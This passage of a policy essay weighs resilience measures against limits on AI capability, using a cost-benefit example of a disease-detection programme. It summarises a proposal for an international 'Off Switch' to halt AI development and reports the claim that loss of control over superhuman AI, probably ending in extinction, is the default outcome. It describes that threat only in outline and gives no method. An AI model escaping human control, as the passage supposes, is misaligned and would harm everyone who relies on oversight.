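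One argument is that an AI model's input often doesn't show whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email could be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password, and the input may be the same in both cases. An email provider is better placed to catch the fraud, because it can see who sent the message and how many people received it.

Resilience measures have an advantage when causation is uncertain, because they also reduce harm from other sources. Suppose a programme for detecting new diseases costs $100 million a year and, like the full safeguard in the earlier example, saves $300 million if AI is a cause of epidemics. Whether or not AI is a cause, it also prevents $50 million of harm a year from natural outbreaks. The programme is then worthwhile if there is more than a one in six chance that AI is a cause, compared with one in three for the full safeguard. If preventing harm from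 natural outbreaks were enough to justify the cost, the programme would be worthwhile even if AI were not a cause.

Resilience may fail because defence may not keep up with the threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, appear much easier to make than to defend against. It proposes that countries build, and eventually use, an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development. It argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want this ability.

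The ability to shut down AI development would be valuable because, like the cheaper safeguard, it would let governments postpone the larger decision until they know more. But it might be expensive, because it would require international agreement and close monitoring of AI chips. A government could also abuse this power.

The case for halting development depends much more on the size of the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superhuman AI soon. Someone who accepts this will support almost any measure likely to help, but someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 could agree about every causal link and still reject a halt as too expensive.

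Resilience and limits on capability can support each other, because a delay gives defenders time to prepare. How much the delay helps depends on the danger and on what the defenders do with the time. Two weeks may be enough to repair a flaw in a company's software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.
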